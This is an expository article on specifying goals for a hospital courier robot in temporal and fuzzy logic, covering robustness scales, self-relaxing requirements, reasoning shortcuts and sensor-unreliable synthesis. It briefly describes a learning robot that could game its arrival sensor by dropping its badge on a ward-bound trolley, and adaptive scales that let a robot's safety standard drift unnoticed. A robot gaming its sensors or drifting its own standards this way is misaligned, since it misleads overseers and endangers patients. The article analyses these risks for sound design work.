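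Harland and colleagues also measure progress by resources. They divide the amount used so far by the sum of that amount and what the rest of the job needs. At the same point in the survey, counting only unavoidable future needs, the figure is 81 per cent. It falls to 53 per cent when the rover decides to use its spectroscope, which needs a drill bit, even though nothing has gone wrong and no work has been undone. These figures measure effort, and Harland and colleagues caution that an agent can use a lot of resources and make almost no progress.

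An agent can have made high progress toward a goal whatever the goal's degree of truth or probability. If the courier is at the ward door with the packet when the shift ends, it has covered most of the route, but `F delivered` is still false. Harland and colleagues argue that maintenance goals such as `G safe` cannot be completed in the ordinary sense, and they define two substitutes for completion. One is how close the goal is to becoming irrelevant, as when the courier is nearly back at its dock. The other applies after something has gone wrong, and is how far the agent has got in fixing it.

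## Thresholds and scales that shift with the setting

The hospital's scale for `safe` runs from half a metre to a metre and a half, probably because whoever set it had an ordinary corridor in mind. No robot can reach the top of that scale in a cramped passage. In an empty hall, a courier robot gets the top score for passing people at a metre and a half, even though it has another ten metres of room.

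### Millimetres and degrees

A robustness score can be misleading even within a single setting if it combines quantities measured on different scales. In *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026) give the example of a robot that must stay at least 2,000 millimetres from a wall while the temperature stays at 18 degrees or above. Robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so a value of −20 may mean that the robot is 20 millimetres too close to the wall or that the room is 20 degrees too cold.

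One shortfall can also hide the other. If the robot is 2 centimetres too close to the wall and the room is 10 degrees too cold, the margins are −20 (in millimetres) and −10, and the robustness stays at −20 even if the room warms up. With the distance in metres, the margins are −0.02 and −10, and the robustness stays at −10 even if the robot moves away from the wall. Changing the unit can't turn a pass into a fail, because each margin keeps its sign, but it can change which of two failing runs has the lower robustness, and so which one a planner that maximizes robustness will choose.

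An engineer can fix this by choosing amounts that matter about equally, say 10 centimetres and 2 degrees, and dividing each margin by the amount in the same unit. The margins are then −0.2 and −5. But the engineer has to know the job well enough to choose those amounts, and as Grover and colleagues point out, the right leeway may differ from one place or moment to the next.

### Paths with a spread

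One example is a robot that moves along a corridor and passes an obstacle. In the narrow part of the corridor, where the margin is 50 centimetres, being 10 centimetres off the ideal line may be fine, but being 40 centimetres off is close to a collision. In the wide part, being 40 centimetres off may be normal, for people as well as robots.

Signal temporal logic can express a target that changes over time, but clumsily. Suppose the robot should gradually move from 2 metres to 0.5 metres from the wall over three seconds. An engineer can write one condition for each second: between 2 and 1.5 metres, then between 1.5 and 1, then between 1 and 0.5. Each condition is a box on a graph of distance against time, and any position inside the box satisfies it. To rank those positions, the engineer has to draw smaller boxes inside the larger ones.

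Grover and colleagues' logic uses whole paths as its basic units instead. An atom in this logic covers a stretch of time and has a mean μ(t), the ideal position at time t, and a spread, which describes how far from the ideal a position may typically fall. In one dimension, a robot at position x is at a distance of

`|x − μ(t)| / s(t)`

from the atom, where s(t) is the standard deviation at time t. The result is the number of standard deviations between the robot and the ideal, so 0 is perfect and higher is worse. (In several dimensions they use the Mahalanobis distance, which also allows for correlations.) For a whole run, the user can take either the largest value along the way or the total over time.

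If the spread is 10 centimetres in a narrow corridor and 40 in a wide one, a courier that is 40 centimetres off the ideal line is 4 standard deviations out in the first and 1 in the second. Dividing by the spread also removes the units problem, because millimetres divided by millimetres give a plain number. In one of Grover and colleagues' examples, the gap between the robot and the ideal grows from 1 to 2 over three seconds while the spread shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. The distance in standard deviations rises from 2 to a maximum of 8, although the gap only doubles, and its average is about 4.3.

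Formulas combine atoms with "or", with U, and with a dot that puts one path after another. For example, `corridor · (left ∨ right)` describes a courier that goes down the corridor and then passes an obstacle on either side. The courier's distance from the formula is its distance from the route it followed more closely.

A mean and a spread are easy to compute from examples, so the logic suits learning from demonstrations. The prototype groups recorded paths by how they begin, fits an atom to each group, finds where the paths depart from that atom, and repeats this on the rest. It then merges nearly identical atoms. From paths that went round an obstacle on both sides, it learned two atoms joined by "or", whereas a single average would have run through the obstacle. From paths that rested, moved at about unit speed for 50 seconds and rested again, it learned a formula with those three phases.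 In a more complicated set, an agent went round an obstacle to a coffee machine and then to another place. The prototype at first produced several near-duplicate atoms from these paths, and the merging step reduced their number.

For comparison, Grover and colleagues ran TeLEx, a tool that fills in the numbers in a signal temporal logic template, on 20 paths around an obstacle. With one box, it found tight bounds around all the paths, but a box that contains the routes on both sides also contains the space between them. With two boxes, it produced a formula that none of the 20 paths satisfied, because it required one coordinate to stay below 1.69 until step 18 but above 2.16 from step 15. The test covered only one tool and three templates, so it is weak evidence about learning signal temporal logic in general.

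The new logic has no "and" or "not", so it cannot express `G ¬close`. Grover and colleagues suggest first checking any hard safety rule in another logic, and setting the distance to infinity if the run breaks the rule. They call their algorithms naive. They also leave open how best to combine hard rules with soft preferences, which problems are decidable, and how to make the methods practical for real robots.

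A more basic difficulty for the hospital is that when the spread comes from demonstrations, the distance measures how unusual a run is, not how dangerous it is. If the porters habitually brush past patients, a courier that learns from them gets a good score for doing the same and a worse one for leaving more room. The spread could be small because the corridor is tight, or because everybody follows a line painted on the floor. An atom also ties each position to a time, so a courier that waits ten seconds for a door and then follows the ideal line exactly is behind schedule for the rest of the run, unless the formula has a separate atom for waiting. The hospital still has to decide how many standard deviations are too many.

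### Dividing by the best possible score

The hospital could instead keep its scale in metres and divide each score by the highest score possible in that place. Suppose the corridor beside the pharmacy is so narrow that a robot can stay at most 0.8 metres from the people it passes. Without the division, every robot would fail a pass mark of 0.5 there, because `safe` cannot exceed 0.3.

| Place | Clearance | `safe` | Best possible `safe` | Share of the best |
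|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy corridor | 0.8 m | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Pharmacy corridor | 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Main hall | 1.0 m | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column seems to be a fair judgement of the robot, since the courier in the first row did everything it could and the one in the main hall used only half the room it had. But the column ranks the risk to patients in reverse, because the courier with the lowest share gave people the most space. A manager who sees only a perfect score for the pharmacy corridor has no reason to widen the corridor or keep visitors out during deliveries.

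The share also becomes unstable when the best possible score is close to 0. If a passage allows at most 0.51 metres, the best possible `safe` score is 0.01, and coming half a centimetre closer than necessary halves the robot's share. If the passage allows only 0.5 metres, the best score is 0 and the share is undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0.

How good a score is also depends on what the robot could have done instead. A score of 0.3 is the best possible if the courier has to use the pharmacy corridor, but it is a poor result if the courier could have gone through the main hall, where the best is 1. The hospital therefore has to decide which choices were the robot's own, such as the speed, the route and perhaps the time of day. A planner that compares routes should not divide each route's score by that route's own best, because the corridor's 0.3 would then count the same as the hall's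 1.

Reporting both numbers, such as 0.2 out of a possible 0.3, avoids most of the trouble. A safety officer needs the 0.2, and an engineer deciding whether to repair the robot needs the comparison with 0.3.

### Safe for a corridor

People make similar adjustments whenever they call something tall or expensive. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, discuss the sentence "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive." The sentence is false in a conversation about space budgets, because Pathfinder was cheap for a mission to outer space, but true in a conversation about things named Pathfinder, which include compasses, mountain bikes and cars. The mission's cost is the same in both conversations, but the comparison class changes. This is the set of similar things that determines how much cost counts as a lot.

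In their analysis, the adjective only relates an object to a degree, such as its cost or height. A separate, unspoken element compares this degree with a standard, which is usually a norm or average for the comparison class. Some adjectives don't need a comparison class. For example, a container is empty if it has nothing in it, whatever other containers are like.

The courier's engineers can separate the two steps in the same way. The clearance in metres is the degree, and the distance required to pass is the standard. Dividing the robot's score by the best possible score compares its behaviour with everything it could have done in that corridor, while using a fuzzy path learned from porters compares it with what porters do there. Both results mean "safe for that corridor", so it is misleading to treat them as simply "safe" and compare them with scores from the main hall.

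"Safe" can also have an absolute meaning, closer to the way "empty" works, that no one will get hurt. A patient is more likely to mean this than "safe by the standards of the pharmacy corridor". A specification needs to make clear which meaning its author intends.

The meaning of "safe" also limits which scales are suitable. Gaio (2009) classes "safe" and "dangerous" as opposite gradable adjectives that allow certain inferences. If it is safe to drive fast in Des Moines, it is safe to drive there, and if it is dangerous to drive in Paris, it is dangerous to drive fast there. Similarly, if passing a patient at 0.8 metres is safe in some corridor, passing at a metre should be safe in the same corridor, other things being equal. The hospital's scale in metres supports this inference wherever the hospital sets the endpoints, but distance from a fuzzy path does not, because too much room counts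 as a deviation just as too little does.

### Software that relaxes its own goals

Software that runs for years will meet conditions its designers did not plan for, and some designers let it change its own standards when that happens. *Fuzzy Goals for Requirements-driven Adaptation*, by Baresi, Pasquale and Spoletini, presents FLAGS, a goal model that extends KAOS, an established method for organizing software requirements as a hierarchy of goals. In FLAGS, a crisp goal is an LTL formula that is either satisfied or not, while a fuzzy goal has a degree of satisfaction from 0 to 1. An adaptive goal contains countermeasures to use when another goal is poorly satisfied.

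One example is a laundry with several washing machines. It should use little energy and keep the backlog of dirty clothes to about five items. These two fuzzy goals conflict, and the backlog goal has the higher priority.

| When | What the system changes |
|---|---|
| Energy goal below 0.8 | It uses only economy programs, and shorter ones as energy use rises |
| Backlog goal below 0.8 | It relaxes the scale of the energy goal |
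| Backlog goal below 0.6, and relaxing the scale hasn't worked | It adds a goal to bring a free machine into use |
| A machine switches off in mid-wash | It adds a goal to restart the machine, with new powder and a new choice of program |

Each countermeasure has a trigger, a condition, an objective and a list of actions. The first two rows show how one change can lead to another. If no economy program is short enough, the laundry can't wash, so the backlog grows until the system relaxes the energy goal. On the relaxed scale, the same energy use gets a higher satisfaction score, so the restriction to economy programs applies less often.

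Baresi and colleagues also loosen the temporal operators. Their fuzzy version of "within t" extends a little past the deadline and gives later instants less weight, so that a slightly late delivery still counts for something. Their version of "always" means "almost always". Under the usual fuzzy rules, a single reading of 0 gives the whole run a score of 0. FLAGS instead replaces readings below a chosen minimum with a penalty based on how many there have been, so a few brief lapses have a limited effect. This would be a mistake for the courier, because the penalty doesn't take into account how close the robot came to a patient. With a minimum of 0.2, passing one patient at 2 centimetres would lower the score as much as passing one at 65.

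People decide the shape of the scales in advance. The engineers consult the users, owners and others with an interest in the system, and those who aren't experts can choose a low, medium or high severity. Once the laundry is running, the goal model triggers the changes, and Baresi and colleagues describe no step at which a person approves them. A change can apply to one running copy of the system or permanently to all future ones. When two countermeasures conflict, the system uses the stronger one or the one that serves the more important goal. Baresi and colleagues admit that this is too simple for some cases, since the countermeasure for one goal may harm a second goal, whose countermeasure then harms the first.

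*RELAX* (2010) describes a requirements language of the same name that expresses flexibility in the wording of a requirement. Engineers usually write requirements with the word SHALL. To relax one, they add a phrase such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS MANY AS POSSIBLE, which the language defines in fuzzy temporal logic. They also record the conditions that make the requirement hard to meet, how the system will monitor those conditions, and which other requirements the change affects.

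The main case study is a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. Her fridge has to detect the food packages inside it, or as many as possible if the requirement is relaxed. Satisfaction is 0 if it detects none and 1 if it detects all of them, so detecting eight packages scores 1 if the fridge contains eight, but less if it contains ten. This again grades by the best achievable result, which works well here because a fridge with fewer packages isn't more dangerous. Relaxing the requirement makes Mary's diet plan less reliable, but it frees resources for an emergency, when a fast alarm matters more.

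Before relaxing a requirement, the engineers must ask whether it has to hold at all times. If it does, it becomes an invariant and keeps its original wording. The stakeholders decide this with help from a requirements engineer. In the case study, the researchers worked from an existing description of the house and simulated the decision themselves, so the study does not show how easily real patients, relatives and nurses would agree.

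FLAGS lists the permitted changes in advance, while RELAX specifies how much slack there is and lets the system choose how to use it. RELAX can handle a wider range of surprises, but people at the hospital will find it harder to predict what the robot will do.

### One purpose in several places

Sometimes a new setting calls for a different goal as well as a different threshold. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) considers robots that learn new skills on their own and may spend time on skills nobody needs. To focus this learning, it separates purposes from desires. In the paper's terms, a purpose is what a person wants, and a desire is the robot's internal version of it. Neither is tied to a particular place, so the robot has to turn the desire into specific goals in each setting.

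For example, a person's purpose may be to have fruit sorted into different containers. In one place this means bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another it means apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The robot's desire may differ from the person's purpose, which Baldassarre and colleagues call the alignment problem. Or the robot may have the right desire but fail to find goals that fulfil it in the new place, which they call the grounding problem. For the courier, "get the medicine to where a nurse can give it" might mean the drawer on one ward and a locked cupboard on the children's ward.

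Each purpose has a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome. A desire that the robot learns from a user gets its values from the user's purpose. A robot with several desires also needs priorities among them. Baldassarre and colleagues advise changing these priorities, not the utility functions, when the context changes. Near children or animals, for instance, the robot should give safety more weight.

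Suppose the courier can take a direct route, which scores 0.4 for safety and 0.9 for promptness, or a detour, which scores 0.9 and 0.3. With equal weights, the direct route wins by 0.65 to 0.6. On the children's ward, where safety has three quarters of the weight, the detour wins by 0.75 to 0.525. The direct route's safety score is still 0.4, so anyone who reads the log can see that the robot's priorities changed while the danger stayed the same. If the hospital had changed the safety scale instead, the same clearance would have scored differently on the two wards. The laundry does change a scale when it relaxes the one for energy, which makes its records harder to compare.

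The framework is a theoretical proposal with an illustrative scenario, so it offers no experimental evidence that robots learn better this way. Shifting priorities helps the courier choose between two routes, but it can't determine whether 0.4 is good enough for either.

### When the rules conflict

Somebody has to set priorities in advance, but Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* that training and rules cannot cover every conflict. Some rules contradict each other outright, and designers can often find these contradictions before the system goes into use. Other rules conflict only in particular situations, because two actions need the same time or space, one action makes another impossible, or the agent doesn't know enough.

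In one simulation by Jones and colleagues, an uncrewed ship has urgent orders to return to base. Twenty nautical miles from port, it learns that a sailor went overboard 5 to 15 miles back. It can go back about 10 miles and still reach port. The researchers ran 1,000 versions of this scenario with policies that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of getting home. A well-tuned policy did well on both counts, but it sometimes headed home after the ship had found the sailor. People generally regard rescue as a duty once they have seen the person in the water. A policy that headed home when fuel was low, unless the ship had already spotted the sailor, gave nearly the same results without abandoning anyone the ship had seen. How much fuel is enough to stay therefore depends on whether the ship has spotted the sailor.

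In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant vessels at once and the ship can protect only one. Ranking the rules doesn't help, because the ship has the same duty to all four. The courier has the same problem when two wards request urgent deliveries at the same time. Jones and colleagues compared going to the nearest vessel, going to the one with the highest ransom, and going where the ship could expect to save the most ransom. The last did best, which isn't surprising, since they measured success by the ransom saved.

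In a variation of this scenario, a memo from command reports that merchant ships of all sizes are now getting water cannons. A ship that ignores the memo may protect vessels that could have defended themselves and leave others exposed. The ship must also judge the source, since a random social media post deserves less weight than a memo from command.

Jones and colleagues derive from such cases seven kinds of knowledge that an agent needs, including what type of conflict it faces, how reliable its information is and what its equipment could do outside its usual role. None of the ten earlier approaches they tabulate provides all seven. Jones and colleagues did not ask people what the ship should do, because they considered the expected answers evident. That seems reasonable for a sailor in the water, but less clearly so when two wards both say their patient comes first.

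### Fixed limits and moving scales

A fixed threshold lets the hospital compare scores across corridors, robots and years, and a robot cannot improve its score by changing the standard. But every robot fails in the pharmacy corridor, so the verdict there doesn't distinguish a careful courier from a reckless one. A courier that must never score below 0.5 would have to refuse to enter that corridor.

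An adaptive threshold keeps the robot working, but it can drift. Suppose the building is getting busier, and the hospital lets the courier relax its scale once a month. If the `safe` score is below 0.8, the courier cuts the distance needed for a full score by 20 centimetres.

| Month | Clearance | Score before the change | Full marks now at | Score after the change | Score on the original scale |
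|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 m | 0.70 | 1.3 m | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.0 m | 0.63 | 1.1 m | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.9 m | 0.67 | 0.9 m | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Each change is small and has a reason. After three months the courier has a perfect score, but it passes people 30 centimetres closer than it did at the start. Only the last column shows the decline, so a hospital that lets a scale shift should also keep calculating the original score.

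Most of these proposals combine the two kinds of threshold. RELAX includes invariants, Grover and colleagues check hard safety rules before they measure any distance, and Baldassarre and colleagues allow an ordering in which the robot must fully satisfy its safety desires before any others count. FLAGS gives less protection than it seems to, because a countermeasure can rewrite or remove even its crisp goals, which are either true or false.

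For the courier, the natural version is a fixed limit at half a metre, which only people can change, and an adjustable scale above it. This seems better than making everything fixed or everything adjustable, although the case for it rests on examples and simulations rather than trials in working hospitals. It also doesn't resolve the conflicts that Jones and colleagues describe. If a nurse has to take an urgent packet from the robot by hand, they will be less than half a metre apart, and `G ¬close` will be false. The hospital can foresee handovers and write an exception for them. For conflicts it can't foresee, it could tell the robot to stop and call a member of staff. Stopping will usually work in a corridor, but not if the robot blocks a resuscitation team.

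## Tying a formula's predicates to the world

A formula constrains only the labels in a trace, so a fixed limit of half a metre is only as reliable as the sensor that measures the distance. If the labelling function labels the world incorrectly, the formula's truth conditions still apply, but the verdict is about something other than what the hospital intended.

Suppose the robot wears a radio badge, and `at_ward` holds whenever a receiver on the ward picks up the badge. If a porter unclips the badge and carries it to the ward, `F at_ward` becomes true, although the robot is still in the pharmacy. A robot that learns by trial and error might learn to do the same, for example by letting its badge drop onto a trolley bound for the ward.

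Sensors also make ordinary mistakes, and temporal operators can magnify them. Suppose the receiver takes a reading every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, and one reading in 1,000 reports a badge that isn't there. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in an hour is 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 83 per cent. A robot that never leaves the pharmacy therefore appears to satisfy `F at_ward` in about five hours out of six. With the same error rate in its distance sensor, a robot that always kept its distance would appear to fail `G ¬close` just as often. Missed detections matter less for F, because a long visit to the ward gives the receiver many chances to detect the badge, but for G every missed detection can hide a violation.

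The hospital could require three reports in a row, with `F (at_ward ∧ X at_ward ∧ X X at_ward)`. That cuts the chance of a false success to about two in a million per hour. It doesn't help with a badge on a trolley, because the receiver reports the badge's position correctly every time.

### Learning symbols from verdicts alone

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) note in *Neural Reward Machines* that the large majority of research on agents that learn from temporal goals assumes the agent can observe every predicate perfectly. Writing a labelling function by hand is feasible for a badge but hard for a camera image, so one alternative is to train a neural network to do the labelling. Labels for individual images are expensive, so the network may have to learn from verdicts on whole sequences, as in the experiments with fuzzy LTLf.

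Andreoni and colleagues illustrate this with a factory whose four activities are cutting, welding, inspecting and packaging. The rule is "do not package until inspection has been completed", written `¬packaging W inspecting`, where `W` is the weak until operator. Training corrects the network when misreading an image leads it to a wrong verdict. But if the network calls every cut a weld and every weld a cut, all its verdicts are still right, so training doesn't correct the swap.

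It is possible to work out exactly what the verdicts can teach. If each image shows one activity, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to match the four real activities to the four names. Short sequences rule out nearly all of them:

- A single image of packaging is a violation, and no other single image is. The network must therefore recognize packaging and never mistake anything else for it.
- Inspecting followed by packaging is compliant, so the network must recognize inspecting.
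- Cutting or welding followed by packaging is a violation, so the network can't take either of them for inspecting.

This leaves four possibilities: the correct matching, the swapped one, and two in which the network uses one name for both cutting and welding. Longer sequences can't narrow these further, because the rule doesn't mention either activity.

A second rule could forbid welding before cutting. If the trainer gives a separate verdict on each rule for every sequence, only the correct matching fits. But if the trainer reports only whether a sequence obeys both rules, the network can swap packaging with welding and inspecting with cutting at the same time. This turns each rule into the other, so the combined verdict never changes.

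(The poor image recognition under Gödel semantics probably had a different cause, since the networks with Product semantics learned most images correctly from the same verdicts.)

### Why the mistake appears later

A system can give accurate answers that comply with its rules but attach the wrong meanings to its concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a reasoning shortcut in their survey of the problem, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

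Some shortcuts come from gaps in the data. In one of the survey's examples, a network is given pairs of handwritten digits and trained only on their sums. If the training set contains just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 forces it to read all four digits correctly.

Other shortcuts come from the rule, and no amount of data removes them. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still gives the right answer in every possible scene, because either one is a reason to stop. But if someone installs the same network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. The new rule is correct and the network applies it, but the network mistakes pedestrians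 for red lights, which the new rule treats differently.

Shortcuts also undermine explanations and proofs. The car may stop for a pedestrian but report a red light as the reason. An engineer may prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but this doesn't guarantee that it stops for actual pedestrians, because the network may have learned to apply that label to something else.

Umili and colleagues looked for this permanent kind of shortcut in temporal goals. Their agent moves around a grid that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and some lava. It knows the formula for its task but not what any of the objects look like, and its reward rises as it completes more of the formula. It earned nearly as much reward as agents that had the correct labels from the start, and generally much more than agents without the formula.

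With five symbols, including one for an empty cell, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible mappings. For tasks that required visits to certain objects, an average of 27.3 mappings, including the correct one, gave the right result on every possible trace. For tasks that also had objects to avoid, the average was 6. The algorithm found these mappings in under a second, while checking every possible mapping took about seven minutes.

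Umili and colleagues call these numbers relatively low, whereas the survey, which Umili also co-wrote, describes them as extremely high. Twenty-seven mappings are less than 1 per cent of the total, but one wrong mapping is enough to mislead the agent. Marconato and colleagues add that these shortcuts did no harm within a single task, because the agent only swapped names. An agent that calls the gem a pickaxe still collects both when the task requires both, but it will bring the gem if its next task is to fetch only the pickaxe.

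### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

The survey compares remedies by whether they removed every shortcut in several test tasks. A dash means that nobody had evaluated the combination.

| Remedy | Digit sums | Abstract patterns | Rendered objects | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the individual concepts | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A few labelled examples per concept | yes | yes | yes | no |
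| Several tasks at once | yes | – | – | – |
| Guessing labels that would explain the verdict | yes | – | – | no |
| Spreading guesses evenly over the concepts | – | – | – | no |
| Processing each object separately | – | no | – | – |

None of the four remedies tested on the driving task removed every shortcut. Full labelling is expensive, and in the worst case it has to cover every combination of concepts. Another option is to make the network redraw the image from its symbols, which catches a network that uses one name for two things but not one that consistently swaps two names.

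However, a few labelled examples can help a great deal. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use a network that turns each image into a point in space. The labelled examples of a concept determine a central point, called a prototype, and the network classifies a new image by its distance from the prototypes. Training on the verdicts therefore also takes account of what each image resembles. They measured concept recognition with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections. With one labelled example per concept, a standard system's score rose from 4 to 96 per cent on a digit task and from 25 to 94 per cent on a task with abstract patterns.

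Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on driving scenes. This is compatible with the "no" in the table, since a remedy can remove many shortcuts without removing all of them. The method depends on images of the same thing ending up close together, which is easier with digits than with crowded streets. For the factory, one labelled picture each of welding and cutting would probably be enough.

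How the rules are connected to the network also matters. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints together in one matrix and find that such design choices are critical for avoiding shortcuts.

It would be better to know before training whether a set of rules allows shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies this question and how much computation it takes to answer. One quick test is whether swapping two concepts in a valid matching ever gives another valid matching. If it does, the rules allow a shortcut, but they may allow one even if no single swap works. In the factory with two rules and a combined verdict, for example, no single swap gives another valid matching, but the double swap does.

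When some shortcuts are unavoidable, the system can at least show which concepts are in doubt. Marconato and colleagues' method, bears, trains several networks on the same verdicts and encourages them to interpret the concepts differently. In the factory, the networks would all identify packaging the same way but differ on which images show welding. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, and people can then label the images that the networks classify differently.

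### A backup goal for unreliable sensors

Even a labelling function with the right meaning will sometimes be wrong. *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input* (Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi, 2024) looks for strategies that still guarantee something when this happens. Synthesis means computing a winning strategy from a formula, or finding that none exists. The environment controls some predicates, called inputs, and the agent controls the rest, called outputs. The paper divides the inputs into reliable and unreliable ones and gives the agent a main goal and a backup goal.

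Whatever inputs arrive, the strategy must reach a point where two conditions hold:

1. The trace, as the sensors reported it, satisfies the main goal.
2. Every trace that differs from it only in the unreliable inputs satisfies the backup goal.

If the sensors were right, the agent has achieved its main goal, and if the unreliable sensors were wrong, it has still achieved the backup goal.

In one example, a hiker in the Alps wants to eat all the berries along a trail except the poisonous ones, but can't reliably tell which are poisonous. The backup goal is not to be sick at the end. If medicinal herbs grow on the trail, the hiker can eat every berry, collect the herbs and take them at the end. Eating only the berries that look safe would meet the main goal but not the backup. If there are no herbs, no strategy guarantees both goals.

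The backup goal usually has to be weaker than the main one. Suppose the courier's camera reports `person` when someone is nearby, and the main goal includes `G (person → stopped)`. If the camera is unreliable and the backup goal contains the same formula, the robot has to satisfy it no matter when people are nearby. Someone could be there at any instant, so the formula amounts to `G stopped`, and the robot can never deliver anything. With `G (person → (stopped ∨ slow))` as the backup, the robot can move slowly along the corridors and stop whenever the camera reports somebody.

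This guarantee is very cautious. Hagemeier and colleagues chose not to use probabilities, so the method treats a camera that fails once a year like one that could be wrong at every instant. The guarantee protects only against errors in inputs that the designer has listed as unreliable, so the badge trick still works if the list leaves out the badge.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTLf synthesis, so in the worst case the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas. Hagemeier and colleagues compared three techniques, allowing each up to 30 minutes per case.

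| Technique | Worst-case running time | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Build and combine automata for the two goals directly | Doubly exponential | Solved the fewest cases |
| Keep track of every state the backup automaton could be in | Triply exponential | Came second |
| Translate everything into monadic second-order logic | Not bounded by any fixed number of exponentials | Solved the most cases |

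The third technique writes the problem as "the main goal holds, and for all values of the unreliable inputs, the backup goal holds", and passes this formula to an existing tool called MONA. In the worst case it is the slowest of the three, but in the tests it was usually the fastest, by orders of magnitude on larger examples. It took at most 2.5 times as long as solving the two goals separately. Hagemeier and colleagues suspect that MONA does well partly because it keeps its automata as small as possible. The second and third techniques solved every hiker example, with trails of up to 50 steps, while the first solved only very short ones. The other tests were a river-crossing puzzle with up to ten sheep and a search through a graph with traps. All the tests were puzzles, so it is hard to say how well the techniques would work in a practical setting such as a hospital.

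### Tasks that the sensors cannot define

Even when every sensor works perfectly, the sensor record sometimes lacks the information needed to define the goal. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) compares three kinds of predicate for building a formula: those about the robot's true states, those about its actions and observations, and those about its knowledge, meaning the set of states it could be in given everything it has done and observed.

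In one example, a robot is in a corridor of ten cells, numbered from left to right. It could start anywhere, it can move left or right, and it has no sensors. The task is to visit cell 1 at some point. The formula over true states is `F cell_1`.

No formula over actions and observations can express this task. Suppose the robot only moves right. If it started in cell 1, it has visited cell 1, but if it started in cell 2, it never will. The record of actions is the same in both cases, so any formula over that record gives both runs the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of them.

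However, the robot can still do the task, because nine moves to the left are certain to bring it to cell 1 wherever it started. It just can't recognize every success. A formula can express the stricter goal "eventually the robot knows that it is in cell 1", but a robot that started in cell 1 and moved right would fail that goal.

Sakçak and colleagues also point out that a formula about the robot's true state can look identical to one about its knowledge. In their version of the logic for knowledge, `cell_1` means that the robot might be in cell 1. After one move to the left, cell 1 is among the nine cells where the robot could be, so `F cell_1` is true even if the robot is in cell 8.

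Some tasks can be defined only in terms of the sensor record. Suppose the robot has a sensor that measures its distance from the left wall but sometimes reports a negative number by mistake. The task "at some point, the sensor gives a negative reading" is easy to write over observations but can't be written over true states, because the robot can be in the same place with or without a faulty reading. Formulas over the robot's actions and observations can express any task that formulas over its knowledge can, but the reverse isn't true.

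The badge trick is a problem of this kind if the hospital's only record is the log from the receiver on the ward. That log is the same whether the robot or a porter brought the badge, so no formula over it can distinguish the two cases. A counter on the robot's wheels would help, because the two cases would then produce different records.

### When the robot gets a new model

A robot may also replace its whole model of the world, for instance when engineers install a more detailed map. The set of states and objects in a model is called its ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) explains that a goal that refers to the old ontology may not be defined in the new one, in which case the agent has to reinterpret the goal before it can pursue it.

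De Blanc considers models with finitely many states and proposes a mapping between the two ontologies, possibly probabilistic, that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible when the agent acts. The value of a new state is then the expected value of the old states it corresponds to. The advantage is that nobody has to translate the goal by hand.

A small example shows what such a translation preserves. The courier robot's old map has two places, the corridor and the ward. The robot can enter the ward or go back to the corridor, and `delivered` is true when the packet is on the ward. The new map divides the ward into a medicine room and a waiting area, each with its own door to the corridor. Entering by either door corresponds to the old "enter", and leaving by either door to the old "go back".

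| Place of the packet on the new map | Place on the old map | `delivered` after translation | Does the hospital want it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Corridor | 0 | no |
| Medicine room | Ward | 1 | yes |
| Waiting area | Ward | 1 | no |

This translation is formally exact because every move on the new map matches a move on the old one, and every predicate keeps its old truth value. Each trace in the new model therefore has the same labels as a trace in the old model, so every LTLf formula gets the same verdict. But the robot can now fulfil `F delivered` by leaving the medicine in the waiting area, and it may do so if that door is closer.

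The translation has preserved the formula but not the goal. The old model couldn't distinguish between the two rooms, so it doesn't indicate which one the hospital meant. To choose between them, the robot needs to know why the hospital wanted the packet on the ward.

A mapping based on behaviour can also be ambiguous. Suppose a robot's goal is to reach the pharmacy floor, using a lift with one button that moves it between two floors. In the new model, the floors are called s and t, and the button still moves the lift between them. Matching the pharmacy floor with s works as well as matching it with t, as with swapping cutting and welding. If the robot gives each mapping a probability of one half, both floors have a value of 0.5 and it has no reason to prefer either. A sign with the floor's name would resolve the ambiguity, as long as both models include the sign.

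De Blanc recommends studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, which they often manage to do. For example, a nurse who learns that the ward has two rooms doesn't start leaving medicine in the waiting area, because the nurse knows what the medicine is for.

### Goals that live in someone else's model

With a new map, engineers can at least inspect both models. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers the harder case in which the goal belongs to a person and the model belongs to a machine. What people want often depends on latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person can't observe directly. For example, a nurse wants a patient to be free of pain but can observe only what the patient says and does. Wentworth asks which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the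 latent variables in a person's model.

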